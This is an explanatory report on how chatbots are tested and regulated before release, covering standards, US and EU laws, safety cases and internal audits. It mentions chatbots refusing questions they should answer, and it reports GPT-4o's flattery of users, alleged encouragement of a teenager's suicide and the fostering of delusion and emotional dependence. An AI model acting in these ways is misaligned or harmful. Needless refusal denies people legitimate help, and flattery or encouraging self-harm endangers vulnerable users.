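Regulators can approve a product without fully understanding how it works. The US Food and Drug Administration approved lithium for mania in 1970, and scientists still can only partly explain its effect. Clinical trials can show whether a drug helps patients with a certain condition at a certain dose, and how often it harms them. A company could in principle run similar trials of a chatbot.

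A drug company has to keep making the same pill, but a chatbot company may change its model or system prompt several times before a long trial ends. The trial would then provide good evidence about a version that nobody uses any more. A chatbot also has no single condition to treat, since people may use it for both homework and advice about a divorce.

In the Microsoft podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Sullivan and Amanda Craig Deckard discuss another weakness of the medical model. Craig Deckard, who works on public policy in Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, had learned from experts that drug regulation concentrates on testing before sale. Monitoring afterward does not always happen, even where the rules require it, partly because regulators have limited resources. In cybersecurity, by contrast, researchers find many faults in products already on sale and report them to the makers,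 sometimes for a reward. Chatbots need both approaches because companies can test for known faults before release but often discover new ones only in use.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, duties, risk assessments, records and reviews through which an organization governs its work with AI. India adopted the text unchanged in 2024 (Bureau of Indian Standards, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system*, 2024), and SIST's *Information technology* (2026) lists a European version.

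Outside auditors can certify an organization that meets the standard. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) sets rules for the certifiers, including on their competence. Speeki, a compliance company, stresses that the certificate applies to the management system, not to individual AI systems. A business that only buys chatbots can hold the same certificate as one that builds them.

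Suppose one company sets its limit at one harmful reply in 1,000 test conversations, and another sets its limit at one in 100,000. Both could earn a certificate if they explain their limits, test against them and review the results. A customer would learn from the certificate that each company has a system for managing risk, but not how often either chatbot gives a harmful reply.

An audit could still expose a serious weakness. In April 2025, an auditor could have asked OpenAI why its Model Spec had a rule against sycophancy when no release test measured it. OpenAI might then have added the test, but its certificate would not have shown how much GPT-4o flattered people.

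### The NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework's four functions are to map a system's risks in context, measure them, manage them, and govern the whole effort through clear responsibilities and a sound culture.

*How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up*, a 2023 analysis from the Federation of American Scientists, compared the framework with OpenAI's preparations for GPT-4. OpenAI had brought in more than 50 outside red-teamers, measured some kinds of harmful content and trained the model to produce less of it. These steps fit the framework fairly well, but the analysis found that the framework offered no concrete way to decide whether they were adequate. For example, NIST advises companies to "regularly evaluate failure costs" when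 making go/no-go decisions, but it doesn't say how often or what cost is too high.

NIST deliberately left this open, and its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". This makes sense for a document that covers every kind of AI, because people can accept more errors from a program that sorts customer reviews than from one that helps doctors. The framework is less helpful for a general-purpose chatbot, because NIST asks developers to determine whether a system achieves its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not expect to know the full range of GPT-4's uses when it released the model.

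In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The profile lists 12 risks and suggests more than 200 actions. The risks include content that recommends self-harm and people becoming emotionally entangled with AI systems, so the profile is more relevant to the failures of ordinary chatbots than most frontier safety frameworks are. A company could use it to find a missing test, but it doesn't define what result counts as a pass.

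Leonard Tang, whose company Haize Labs tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, told Sherwood News in late 2024 that the NIST framework was "very underspecified" about what to test (*The crash test dummies for new AI models*). Tang's company might benefit from stricter testing rules, but the federation, which has no testing business, had reached much the same conclusion.

### The European standards

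Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that follows a "harmonised" standard, one that the EU has officially recognized, is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. A joint committee of two standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, is writing these standards.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on October 21, 2026, lists one finished harmonised standard and describes the rest as still in development. The committee writing the standards missed its original deadline of April 2025. Lawmakers acknowledged in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that late standards had made compliance harder than expected. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 18 published documents from the same committee, but these include reports and standards on other subjects, such as the skills of a professional AI ethicist.

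The finished standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. An earlier draft drew 1,288 comments and failed a vote that closed in January 2026, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). CEN-CENELEC adopted the final version on July 12, and the EU recognized it on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

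The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), sets rules for a company's work rather than for the chatbot itself. In the draft, quality means compliance with the parts of the AI Act that apply to providers. It covers responsibilities, records, verification, changes to systems, monitoring and incident reports. Controlling changes would be valuable for chatbots, because companies change them constantly. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) declares that the standard "changes everything", which may be true for compliance departments.

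CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) comes closer to addressing how safe a system must be. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It also sets requirements for testing, some of it in real-world conditions. A provider would have to choose a limit and collect evidence that its system met it. An outsider could check that reasoning, but two providers might choose very different limits.

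Both documents support rules for high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring or law enforcement, so they would not normally apply to a general-purpose chatbot. The European Parliament found that the Commission, the EU's executive, had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. The Commission instead points developers of these models to a code of practice.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | What it governs | Limit on harmful answers |
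|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in 2023 | An organization's AI management system | The organization decides |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Published in 2023, voluntary | How an organization identifies and handles AI risks | The organization decides |
| NIST generative AI profile | Published in 2024, voluntary | Risks and suggested actions for generative AI | None |
| EN 18286 | Recognized under the AI Act in October 2026 | A provider's quality management system | None in the 2025 draft's stated aims |
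| European risk management draft | Sent out for comment in May 2026 | How a provider assesses and reduces risk | The provider decides |

Other committees are working on measurement. In February 2026, ETUC reported progress on a standard for evaluating the accuracy of language systems and on another for AI "nudging", the use of AI to steer people's choices. International members had also approved a new project on evaluating large language models. These projects could eventually give companies common tests, which are needed before anyone can set a common pass mark. But an accuracy test would not show whether a chatbot encourages a lonely user to depend on it.

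Outsiders have difficulty judging this work because the drafting projects are subject to confidentiality rules. On November 27, the European Ombudsman announced that it had asked the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### China's pass marks

China's GB/T 45654-2025 includes specific numbers. It took effect on November 1, 2025, and covers generative AI services offered to the public. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), lists 31 types of risk in five groups: content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and failure to meet the needs of specialized services such as counseling.

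A company builds three banks of questions, updates them at least monthly, and tests its model on random samples from each.

| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

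Only the 90% mark is in the main requirements. The bank sizes and refusal marks are in an appendix of reference methods. The prefix "GB/T" means that the standard is recommended, though it supports the official process by which companies register their services.

The limit on unnecessary refusals is a good idea. A chatbot that refused every question would produce no harmful answers, but it would fail this third test. The standard also requires companies to have a procedure for repeating their safety assessment after important updates, so a good result on an old version would not be enough.

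### What passing China's test shows

A company that passes has shown that its model gave acceptable answers to at least 90% of the sampled questions. The result depends heavily on how hard those questions were. Two companies could both score 92%, one on blunt requests that almost any model would refuse and the other on subtle attempts to trick the model. Companies may also use risky test questions to improve their models, and the standard does not require them to keep the final assessment questions out of training.

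As with OpenAI's benchmarks of difficult prompts, a 10% failure rate here does not mean that one in ten answers to the public may be harmful. The 90% mark also applies to the model's output before any filtering, so it does not directly measure what the public receives. A good filter could make the finished service much safer.

An overall score can also hide complete failure on one subject. Self-harm does not have its own category, and the closest is endangering someone's physical or mental health, for which the appendix suggests at least 20 questions. If a company includes exactly 20 in a bank of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them, and a model could fail them all and lose only about one percentage point.

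Political subjects get more attention. The appendix suggests at least 50 questions for each type of content in the "socialist core values" group, which includes harming the national image as well as promoting terrorism. A chatbot might lose points for an accurate criticism of the government. Companies elsewhere could copy the method, including its question banks and limits on refusals, without the list of forbidden subjects.

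The tests also use questions rather than long conversations, so they could miss a chatbot gradually reinforcing a delusion. China's standard is therefore a performance standard based on limited tests, and nobody has published evidence that scores on those tests predict how often a chatbot harms its users.

### A safety case for one claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil and gas after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain why its own installation is safe, which is useful when no general standard could cover every design.

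"This chatbot does not encourage self-harm" is too broad a claim to prove, because a single bad reply would refute it. An invented company might instead claim that one particular version encourages self-harm in fewer than one in a million conversations with adults. It would need to support several smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence the company could offer | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The company can recognize encouragement of self-harm | Clinicians define it, label sample conversations and check the automated grader against their labels | Good for explicit replies, weaker for subtle ones |
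| 2. The public will get the version tested | The release software accepts only the tested model, system prompt, settings and filters | Strong |
| 3. Failures are rare in ordinary use | The company replays three million recent conversations and finds no failure | Moderate |
| 4. Failures stay rare when a person at risk talks with the chatbot for hours | Simulated conversations and difficult past cases | Evidence runs out here |
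| 5. The company can detect and stop failures after release | Drills in which staff plant known failures and practice a rollback | Moderate |
| 6. The remaining risk is acceptable | A recorded decision with reasons | No agreed limit exists |

By the rule of three, the replays in claim 3 would support a failure rate below one in a million. But if one conversation in 1,000 involves someone at risk of self-harm, the company has tested only about 3,000 such conversations, which supports a failure rate of no more than one in 1,000 in those conversations. If the chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, 100,000 of them would involve someone at risk, and up to 100 failures a day among them would be consistent with the evidence.

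Even this calculation assumes a grader that catches every failure. Each replay, as in OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, tests only one new reply, so the company would turn to simulated users for claim 4. Simulated users can reveal faults, but no one has shown that a program playing a suicidal person behaves enough like a real one to predict a failure rate. A company also cannot ethically assign people in crisis to a chatbot it suspects of being dangerous to measure the difference.

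Writing the argument down makes this gap easier to act on. The company could direct people at risk to human help, limit very long sessions as Microsoft did with Bing, or withhold the version. Each choice would need its own evidence, but managers would know which assumption they were relying on.

A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork. A chatbot company that has already chosen its launch date could make the same mistake, so someone outside the product team should look for flaws in the argument before the company relies on it.

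### Is building a chatbot still alchemy?

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, compared building AI models to alchemy in her testimony. Alchemists developed useful techniques by trial and error but could not reliably predict what a new mixture would do. OpenAI similarly did not predict what its changes to GPT-4o would do when combined.

Rumman Chowdhury, who once led an ethics team at Twitter and now runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, gave a similar assessment at an AI summit in India in February 2026. Dasgupta (2026), in *World lacks rigorous scientific methods to test AI safety*, summarized her as saying that the testing tools are scientifically inadequate. Chowdhury also argued that companies' voluntary commitments would not last unless the law required them. She had seen one responsible AI team dissolved after a corporate takeover, and she had left a government post when a new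 administration reorganized the office.

Microsoft's Craig Deckard is more hopeful but describes many of the same gaps. She wants tests that define and measure risks in a scientifically valid way, common methods for running them, and results that people can use to make decisions. She also conceded that good practice is less developed for complete products, which Microsoft sells, than for the models inside them. She expects common methods to help most, because small companies could use tests they could never design themselves. But she learned from other industries that early choices about testing can be hard to reverse, which is a reason not to make a weak test the standard too soon.

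The evidence since Chowdhury spoke supports some of this optimism. OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-5.4's misbehavior had mixed results, but registering predictions and then checking them is how scientists find out whether their predictions work. The comparison to alchemy is therefore too harsh for common, well-defined failures in conversations like those a company already has, though it remains fair for rare failures, vulnerable users and new abilities, where developers still learn mostly by trying things.

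| Part of a mature discipline | What exists for chatbots | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Published rules for behavior, such as OpenAI's Model Spec | Measurable limits for most of those rules |
| Margin | Pass marks on some tests | Knowledge of how far a passing score is from serious harm |
| Model of failure | Lists of known faults and partial explanations | A way to predict new faults from a model's design |
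| Predictive tests | Useful forecasts of some common misbehavior | Reliable forecasts for rare faults and long conversations |
| Independent certification | Certificates for management systems, and outside tests of some models | A certificate that covers a chatbot's answers |
| Shared accident investigation | Company postmortems, press reports and court evidence | A routine public investigation with access to company records |

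Investigators can study past faults now, even though predicting new ones will take scientific progress. xAI and OpenAI traced much of what went wrong in their 2025 failures by comparing versions and instructions. An independent investigator with the same records could have repeated their experiments, and would also have been free to name the person who approved the release.

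## What does the law require before a chatbot is released?

American and European laws generally require companies to produce records for a chatbot, such as a risk assessment, a published report or a filing with a regulator, but not to get official permission before releasing it. The duties most relevant to everyday chatbots are in California's SB 1119, and most of them do not begin until July 2027.

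### Adam's Law

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026. It is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI over his suicide. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes it as the only US law that requires companion chatbot operators to assess risks to children and submit to independent child safety audits.

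The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect this definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions. ChatGPT, which has a memory and a conversational personality, seems to fit. The law exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants, chatbots that colleges offer only for education, and chatbots that employers offer only to their staff.

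Most of the duties apply only to companies that let children under 18 use their chatbots. A company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. If it keeps children out, it only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so.

From July 1, 2027, California's SB 1119 requires a company to document a risk assessment before it offers a new or "substantially modified" companion chatbot in the state (enacted text in GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. It must summarize the results of any tests for these harms, explain the methods, and list any child safety experts who helped design new methods. A company that used only public benchmarks must justify doing no other tests.

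Before the release, the company must also take measures that "reasonably mitigate" any risk it found in the assessment. This duty constrains the decision whether to release, because a company that found a serious danger to children and launched without addressing it would be breaking the law. However, the law sets no pass mark for the assessment, and the company does not have to send it to the state.

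Companies must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behavior toward children. These include expressing romantic interest, encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and "excessive praise or flattery". The list covers much of what went wrong with GPT-4o and with Meta's rules for its chatbots, but only for children, and many of the people who had delusional conversations with ChatGPT were adults.

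### What is a substantial modification?

SB 1119 defines a substantial modification as a "new version, new release, or other update" that "materially changes its functionality or performance". The wording can be read in two ways. If the material-change condition applies only to "other update", every new version needs an assessment, but if it applies to all three, a company can skip the assessment for a new version it considers much the same as the last.

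The larger difficulty is that a company may need to test a change to find out whether it is material. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be fairly subtle, so under this law it might have skipped the assessment that could have shown the update was material. Accidental changes are even harder to assess. When xAI's software brought back Grok's old instructions in July 2025, nobody at the company knew there was a modification to assess.

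*California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable* (Brinsa, 2026) suggests that a new model, a memory upgrade or a change that makes a chatbot warmer could each require a new assessment. This reading seems sensible, since warmth affects several of the behaviors the law lists. But a company could argue that tone is neither functionality nor performance, and the law's wording does not settle the point.

Earlier versions of the bill, listed by CalMatters (2026), required an assessment every year whether or not the chatbot had changed. Under the final law, a chatbot already on sale in July 2027 needs no assessment until its operator substantially modifies it, so the definition of a substantial modification matters more.

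### Audits and penalties

An operator must arrange its first child safety audit by January 1, 2029, or before it first offers a companion chatbot to the public, whichever is later. Further audits follow every two years. The operator also needs an audit before releasing a substantial modification if its own assessment shows an increased risk to children. This gives the operator a reason to assess the risk less thoroughly, because finding no increase avoids an audit. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

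The auditor examines the company's policies, its tests of protective measures, and its internal controls, and checks whether the company has given senior staff real authority over those controls. This resembles an audit of a management system more than a test of the chatbot's answers. The attorney general receives a summary, the public receives a shorter one, and the full report stays confidential.

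SB 1119 contains two versions of the audit section. The first applies if another bill, AB 1405, takes effect by January 1, 2027, and the second applies if it does not. Both set the same audit schedule, but only the second includes its own rules on auditors' independence and requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost a company up to $50 million. Families can sue over actual harm caused by a breach of the rules on crisis response, default settings and the chatbot's behavior. They cannot sue under SB 1119 just because the company skipped its risk assessment, though they might use the omission as evidence.

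### What California requires now

Until January, SB 243 sets the rules for companion chatbots. Newsom signed it in 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Operators may not let a companion chatbot talk with users unless they have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. They must also tell users they are talking to AI if the users might otherwise think it was a person. When operators know a user is a minor, they must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content and remind the user every three hours to take a break.

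SB 243 requires a company to have the protocol in order to operate at all, but does not require it to test a new version or document why that version is fit for release. Its right to sue is broader in one respect, because anyone injured by a violation can recover the greater of actual damages and $1,000 per violation, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

SB 1119 repeals SB 243's special rules for known minors. Read literally, the bill ends those rules on January 1, 2027, but its new rules on chatbots' behavior toward children don't start until July 1. Unless lawmakers close the gap, California will have fewer protections for children in the first half of 2027 than it has now. The suicide protocol will remain in force.

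### Laws about catastrophic risk

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. It regulates frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model.

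By the time such a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a report summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. The developer can deploy the model without waiting for anyone to read the report. It explains in its own framework when a modification is large enough to require a new report.

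SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain acts without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Like OpenAI's framework, SB 53 therefore leaves out harm spread over many separate conversations. Its whistleblower protections cover only employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of SB 53, so a tester who objected that a chatbot was too flattering would not normally qualify.

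Under SB 53, giving outsiders access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it also does not count as "deploying" it. A company might argue that a small public trial, like Microsoft's test of an early GPT-4 in India, falls within this exception.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) contains almost the same duties to publish a framework and a report. New York adds a requirement that a large developer have a current disclosure statement on file to deploy a frontier model in the state. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* shows that the statement covers the developer's identity, owners and contacts, not the safety of its models. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened.

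The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers replaced that text with a less strict version in 2026. They also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

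Illinois followed in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring annual independent audits of large developers. Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the audits and safety frameworks become mandatory only in January 2028.

### The European Union

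The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose such risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

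The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, using criteria they set themselves. They also agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model around the time of release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign but must still obey the act.

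The AI Office does not approve models in advance, but the Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Every signatory to the code must assess four specified systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Manipulation here means influencing large populations or important decision-makers, so, as in OpenAI's framework, it hardly covers one person's dependence on a chatbot. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, so a developer can choose to consider dependence.

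A separate part of the AI Act deals more directly with harm to individuals. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or hardship in ways that distort their behavior and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban could cover a companion chatbot, but it does not prescribe a test that a company must run before release.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Duty tied to release | What it leaves out |
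|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | In force | Have a protocol on suicide and self-harm | Testing of new versions |
| SB 1119 | Most duties begin July 2027 | Assess and reduce risks to children | Adults |
| SB 53 | In force | Publish a framework and a report on catastrophic risks | Harm to users one at a time |
| RAISE Act | Begins January 2027 | As in SB 53, plus a filed disclosure statement | Harm to users one at a time |
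| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | In force and enforceable | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Most individual dependence |

### The federal government's informal power

No federal law specifically requires companies to test chatbots for harm to children, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) points out. The federal government has focused on national security instead. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. The review is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

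That same month, however, the government showed that it could take a model off the market. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Export controls protect national security by restricting the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. They are not meant to establish whether a chatbot is good for its users. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

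CNBC reported in July that officials had begun deciding which companies could have early access to the most powerful models. A White House official replied that the government does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Both accounts can be formally true, since a company may be free to ignore a request but has known since June what the government can do. Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that bypassing the review would be risky (Ramkumar, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, 2026).

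Ramkumar's sources said the framework, finished around the start of August, covers only closed American models with leading abilities in cybersecurity. It exempts American open-weight models, which anyone can download. The government had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not check which models it covered. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking and its public accountability. A company cannot plan for unwritten criteria as it could for a published test, because it cannot know in advance what will satisfy the official applying them.

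Congress could also weaken the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan to override state AI laws for three years.

### How an internal warning becomes evidence

Even where no law requires a test before release, a company can be liable for harm afterward. Injured people or their families usually sue for negligence, arguing that the company failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable danger, and for product liability, arguing that the design was defective or that the company failed to warn users. They must also show that the product contributed to the harm, which is difficult in cases of suicide or violence. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

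Before a trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Suppose a tester writes, "This version agrees with users who say they want to die," and a manager releases it the next day. The message would help show that the danger was foreseeable and that the company could have waited. If a senior executive read the message and allowed the release anyway, it might also support punitive damages, which California courts award for especially blameworthy conduct. The New Mexico lawsuit revealed Meta's internal objections in much the same way.

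In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged the 16-year-old's suicide and helped him plan it. They also allege that OpenAI rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o and weakened its safeguards on self-harm before his death. OpenAI denies liability. In its November 2025 reply to the court, it argued that Adam had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Brinsa noted in September 2026 that the allegations remained unproven.

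A warning helps a plaintiff only if it concerns the danger and the version at issue in the case. Adam Raine died on April 11, 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the update that its testers thought felt slightly off. Their concerns about it cannot show what OpenAI knew about the version he used, but earlier complaints about flattery or emotional reliance might.

The lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting concern a different kind of warning, one to the police. In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over messages about violence. The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had wanted to alert the Canadian police and that managers decided against it. Victims' families have sued, alleging that OpenAI recognized the danger and failed to act. The company said the account had not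 met its threshold for a police report, a credible and imminent risk of serious harm. Sam Altman later apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

These claims are mainly about how OpenAI handled a user it had already identified, not whether it should have released ChatGPT, but they show how an internal disagreement can become central to a lawsuit. The employees' reported objections are evidence that someone saw a danger. The managers' decision may still have been reasonable, and a court has to judge it by what they knew at the time.

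The threat of a lawsuit encourages companies to take warnings seriously, but also to discourage people from writing them down. SB 1119 partly counters this by making the risk assessment compulsory, so having no record is itself a violation. The effect of a lawsuit also depends on whether the company can pay. Character.AI, which faced claims that its companions had contributed to several teenagers' suicides, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

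### Should companies have a duty of care?

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose one on chatbot companies to protect minors, and to require the companies to run safety tests and publish the results. The group argues that companies can abandon voluntary commitments that hurt growth, and that teenagers may move to whichever chatbot has the fewest safeguards. A general duty would also cover dangers that lawmakers did not think to list, which is valuable because chatbots keep changing.

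Ordinary negligence law already requires reasonable care in many situations. A statute would remove some doubt about whether that obligation applies to chatbots, and could let prosecutors act before anyone is hurt. The advocacy group also argues that such a law would probably have made OpenAI find and fix faults in ChatGPT for Teens, which Common Sense Media rated an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026. That is less certain, because tests required by law may still miss what happens in a long conversation.

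Opponents of a broad duty of care can object that it does not specify how safe a chatbot must be. No engineering standard does either, so a company might learn the limit only from a jury's verdict. It might respond by refusing to serve children at all. Newsom had a similar concern in 2025 when he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's chatbots, fearing that its restrictions could amount to a ban on their use by minors. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which deals with frontier models, favors starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a stronger argument against detailed rules than against a duty of care, whose lack of detail lets it adapt as the technology changes.

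The uncertainty is also smaller for some faults than for others. A company would struggle to predict whether a jury would excuse a failure that occurs once in a million conversations, but could much more easily predict the jury's reaction to a danger that its own staff had reported and could have tested in a few days.

The versions of California's SB 1119 collected by CalMatters show that the bill at one stage placed a general duty on operators to ensure that a companion chatbot did not pose "an unreasonable risk" of harm to a minor. It also allowed families to seek punitive damages under the bill. The final law has neither provision, but it still requires "reasonable measures" against the 14 listed behaviors, so judges and juries will have to decide what a reasonable chatbot company would have done.

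## What oversight should exist before a chatbot is released?

Most proposals for overseeing AI releases divide the work among the team that builds the product, specialists who challenge that team, and auditors who check both and report to the board of directors or the public. These proposals give the specialists and auditors a lot of information but rarely the power to stop a release. A company that adopted them would also need routine controls on small changes, because several of the best-documented chatbot failures began with a prompt edit or an update that the chatbot's developer expected to be subtle.

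### The three lines model

Banks and many other companies assign responsibility for risk through the "three lines" model. The first line is the managers who provide the product and are responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists, such as a risk or compliance team, who advise those managers and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which stays out of daily operations and tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs.

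In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), the GovAI researcher Jonas Schuett applied the model to AI companies. The manager of each product or research project would be responsible for its risks, and one executive, such as the chief technology officer, would have ultimate responsibility. A chief risk officer would be accountable for the risk management process and report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The head of internal audit would report to the board's audit committee.

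The model is meant to prevent a risk from going unmanaged because each team assumes another is handling it. For example, several departments approved Meta's chatbot rules, but nobody has been publicly named as responsible for the passage about children.

There is little evidence that the three lines of defense model works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75% of those who knew the model said their organizations followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Financial scandals have happened at companies that used it, though those companies may have applied it badly. One known weakness is that a risk team may see only what the product team chooses to show it.

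### What could internal auditors check?

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that AI companies need a permanent internal audit department because outside directors work part-time and rely on executives for information, as OpenAI's former directors did with GPT-4.

Schuett gives several reasons why a company's tests may mislead it. The company may never have tested for a particular danger, and behavior in the lab may not carry over to real use. The people running the tests may also play down a bad result because they want the product to launch. Internal auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests and attend the meetings where staff interpret the results. They could also check whether the company actually follows its own safety framework or only meets its formal requirements.

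The auditors could not block a release themselves, so their influence would depend on whether the board was willing to act. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4. Schuett thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods and told the board, which might have made the company repeat the work and delay the launch by weeks or months.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of the model, of the technical systems around it, and of governance, which includes who approves releases and who can override a refusal. Governance audits cost the least, and their findings stay valid longest because companies seldom change who makes decisions. But they can miss what happens in practice. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had written policies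 for risks and incidents but left known security flaws unrepaired.

Internal audit is too slow to approve individual chatbot updates. Companies in most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues suggest a rapid review for cases such as a release without the required safety approval, but even that takes six to eight weeks. OpenAI released and withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o in less than a week. Auditors can more usefully check whether the approval process works, for instance by picking 20 past releases and looking for the test results, signatures and overrides.

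Managers can also capture an internal audit department. Schuett concedes that executives often find informal ways to influence their auditors, and that few people understand both auditing and AI. Gomez and colleagues favor a head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists. This would ease the skills shortage but only partly prevent capture, since a specialist who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient.

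### Auditing one product before launch

Another proposal brings auditors into the development of a single product. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, most of whom worked at Google, describe an internal audit with five stages:

1. Scoping: Auditors review what the product is for and whom it might harm.
2. Mapping: They identify who built each part and begin a list of ways it could fail.
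3. Artifact collection: They gather the product team's documents and may require the team to write any that are missing.
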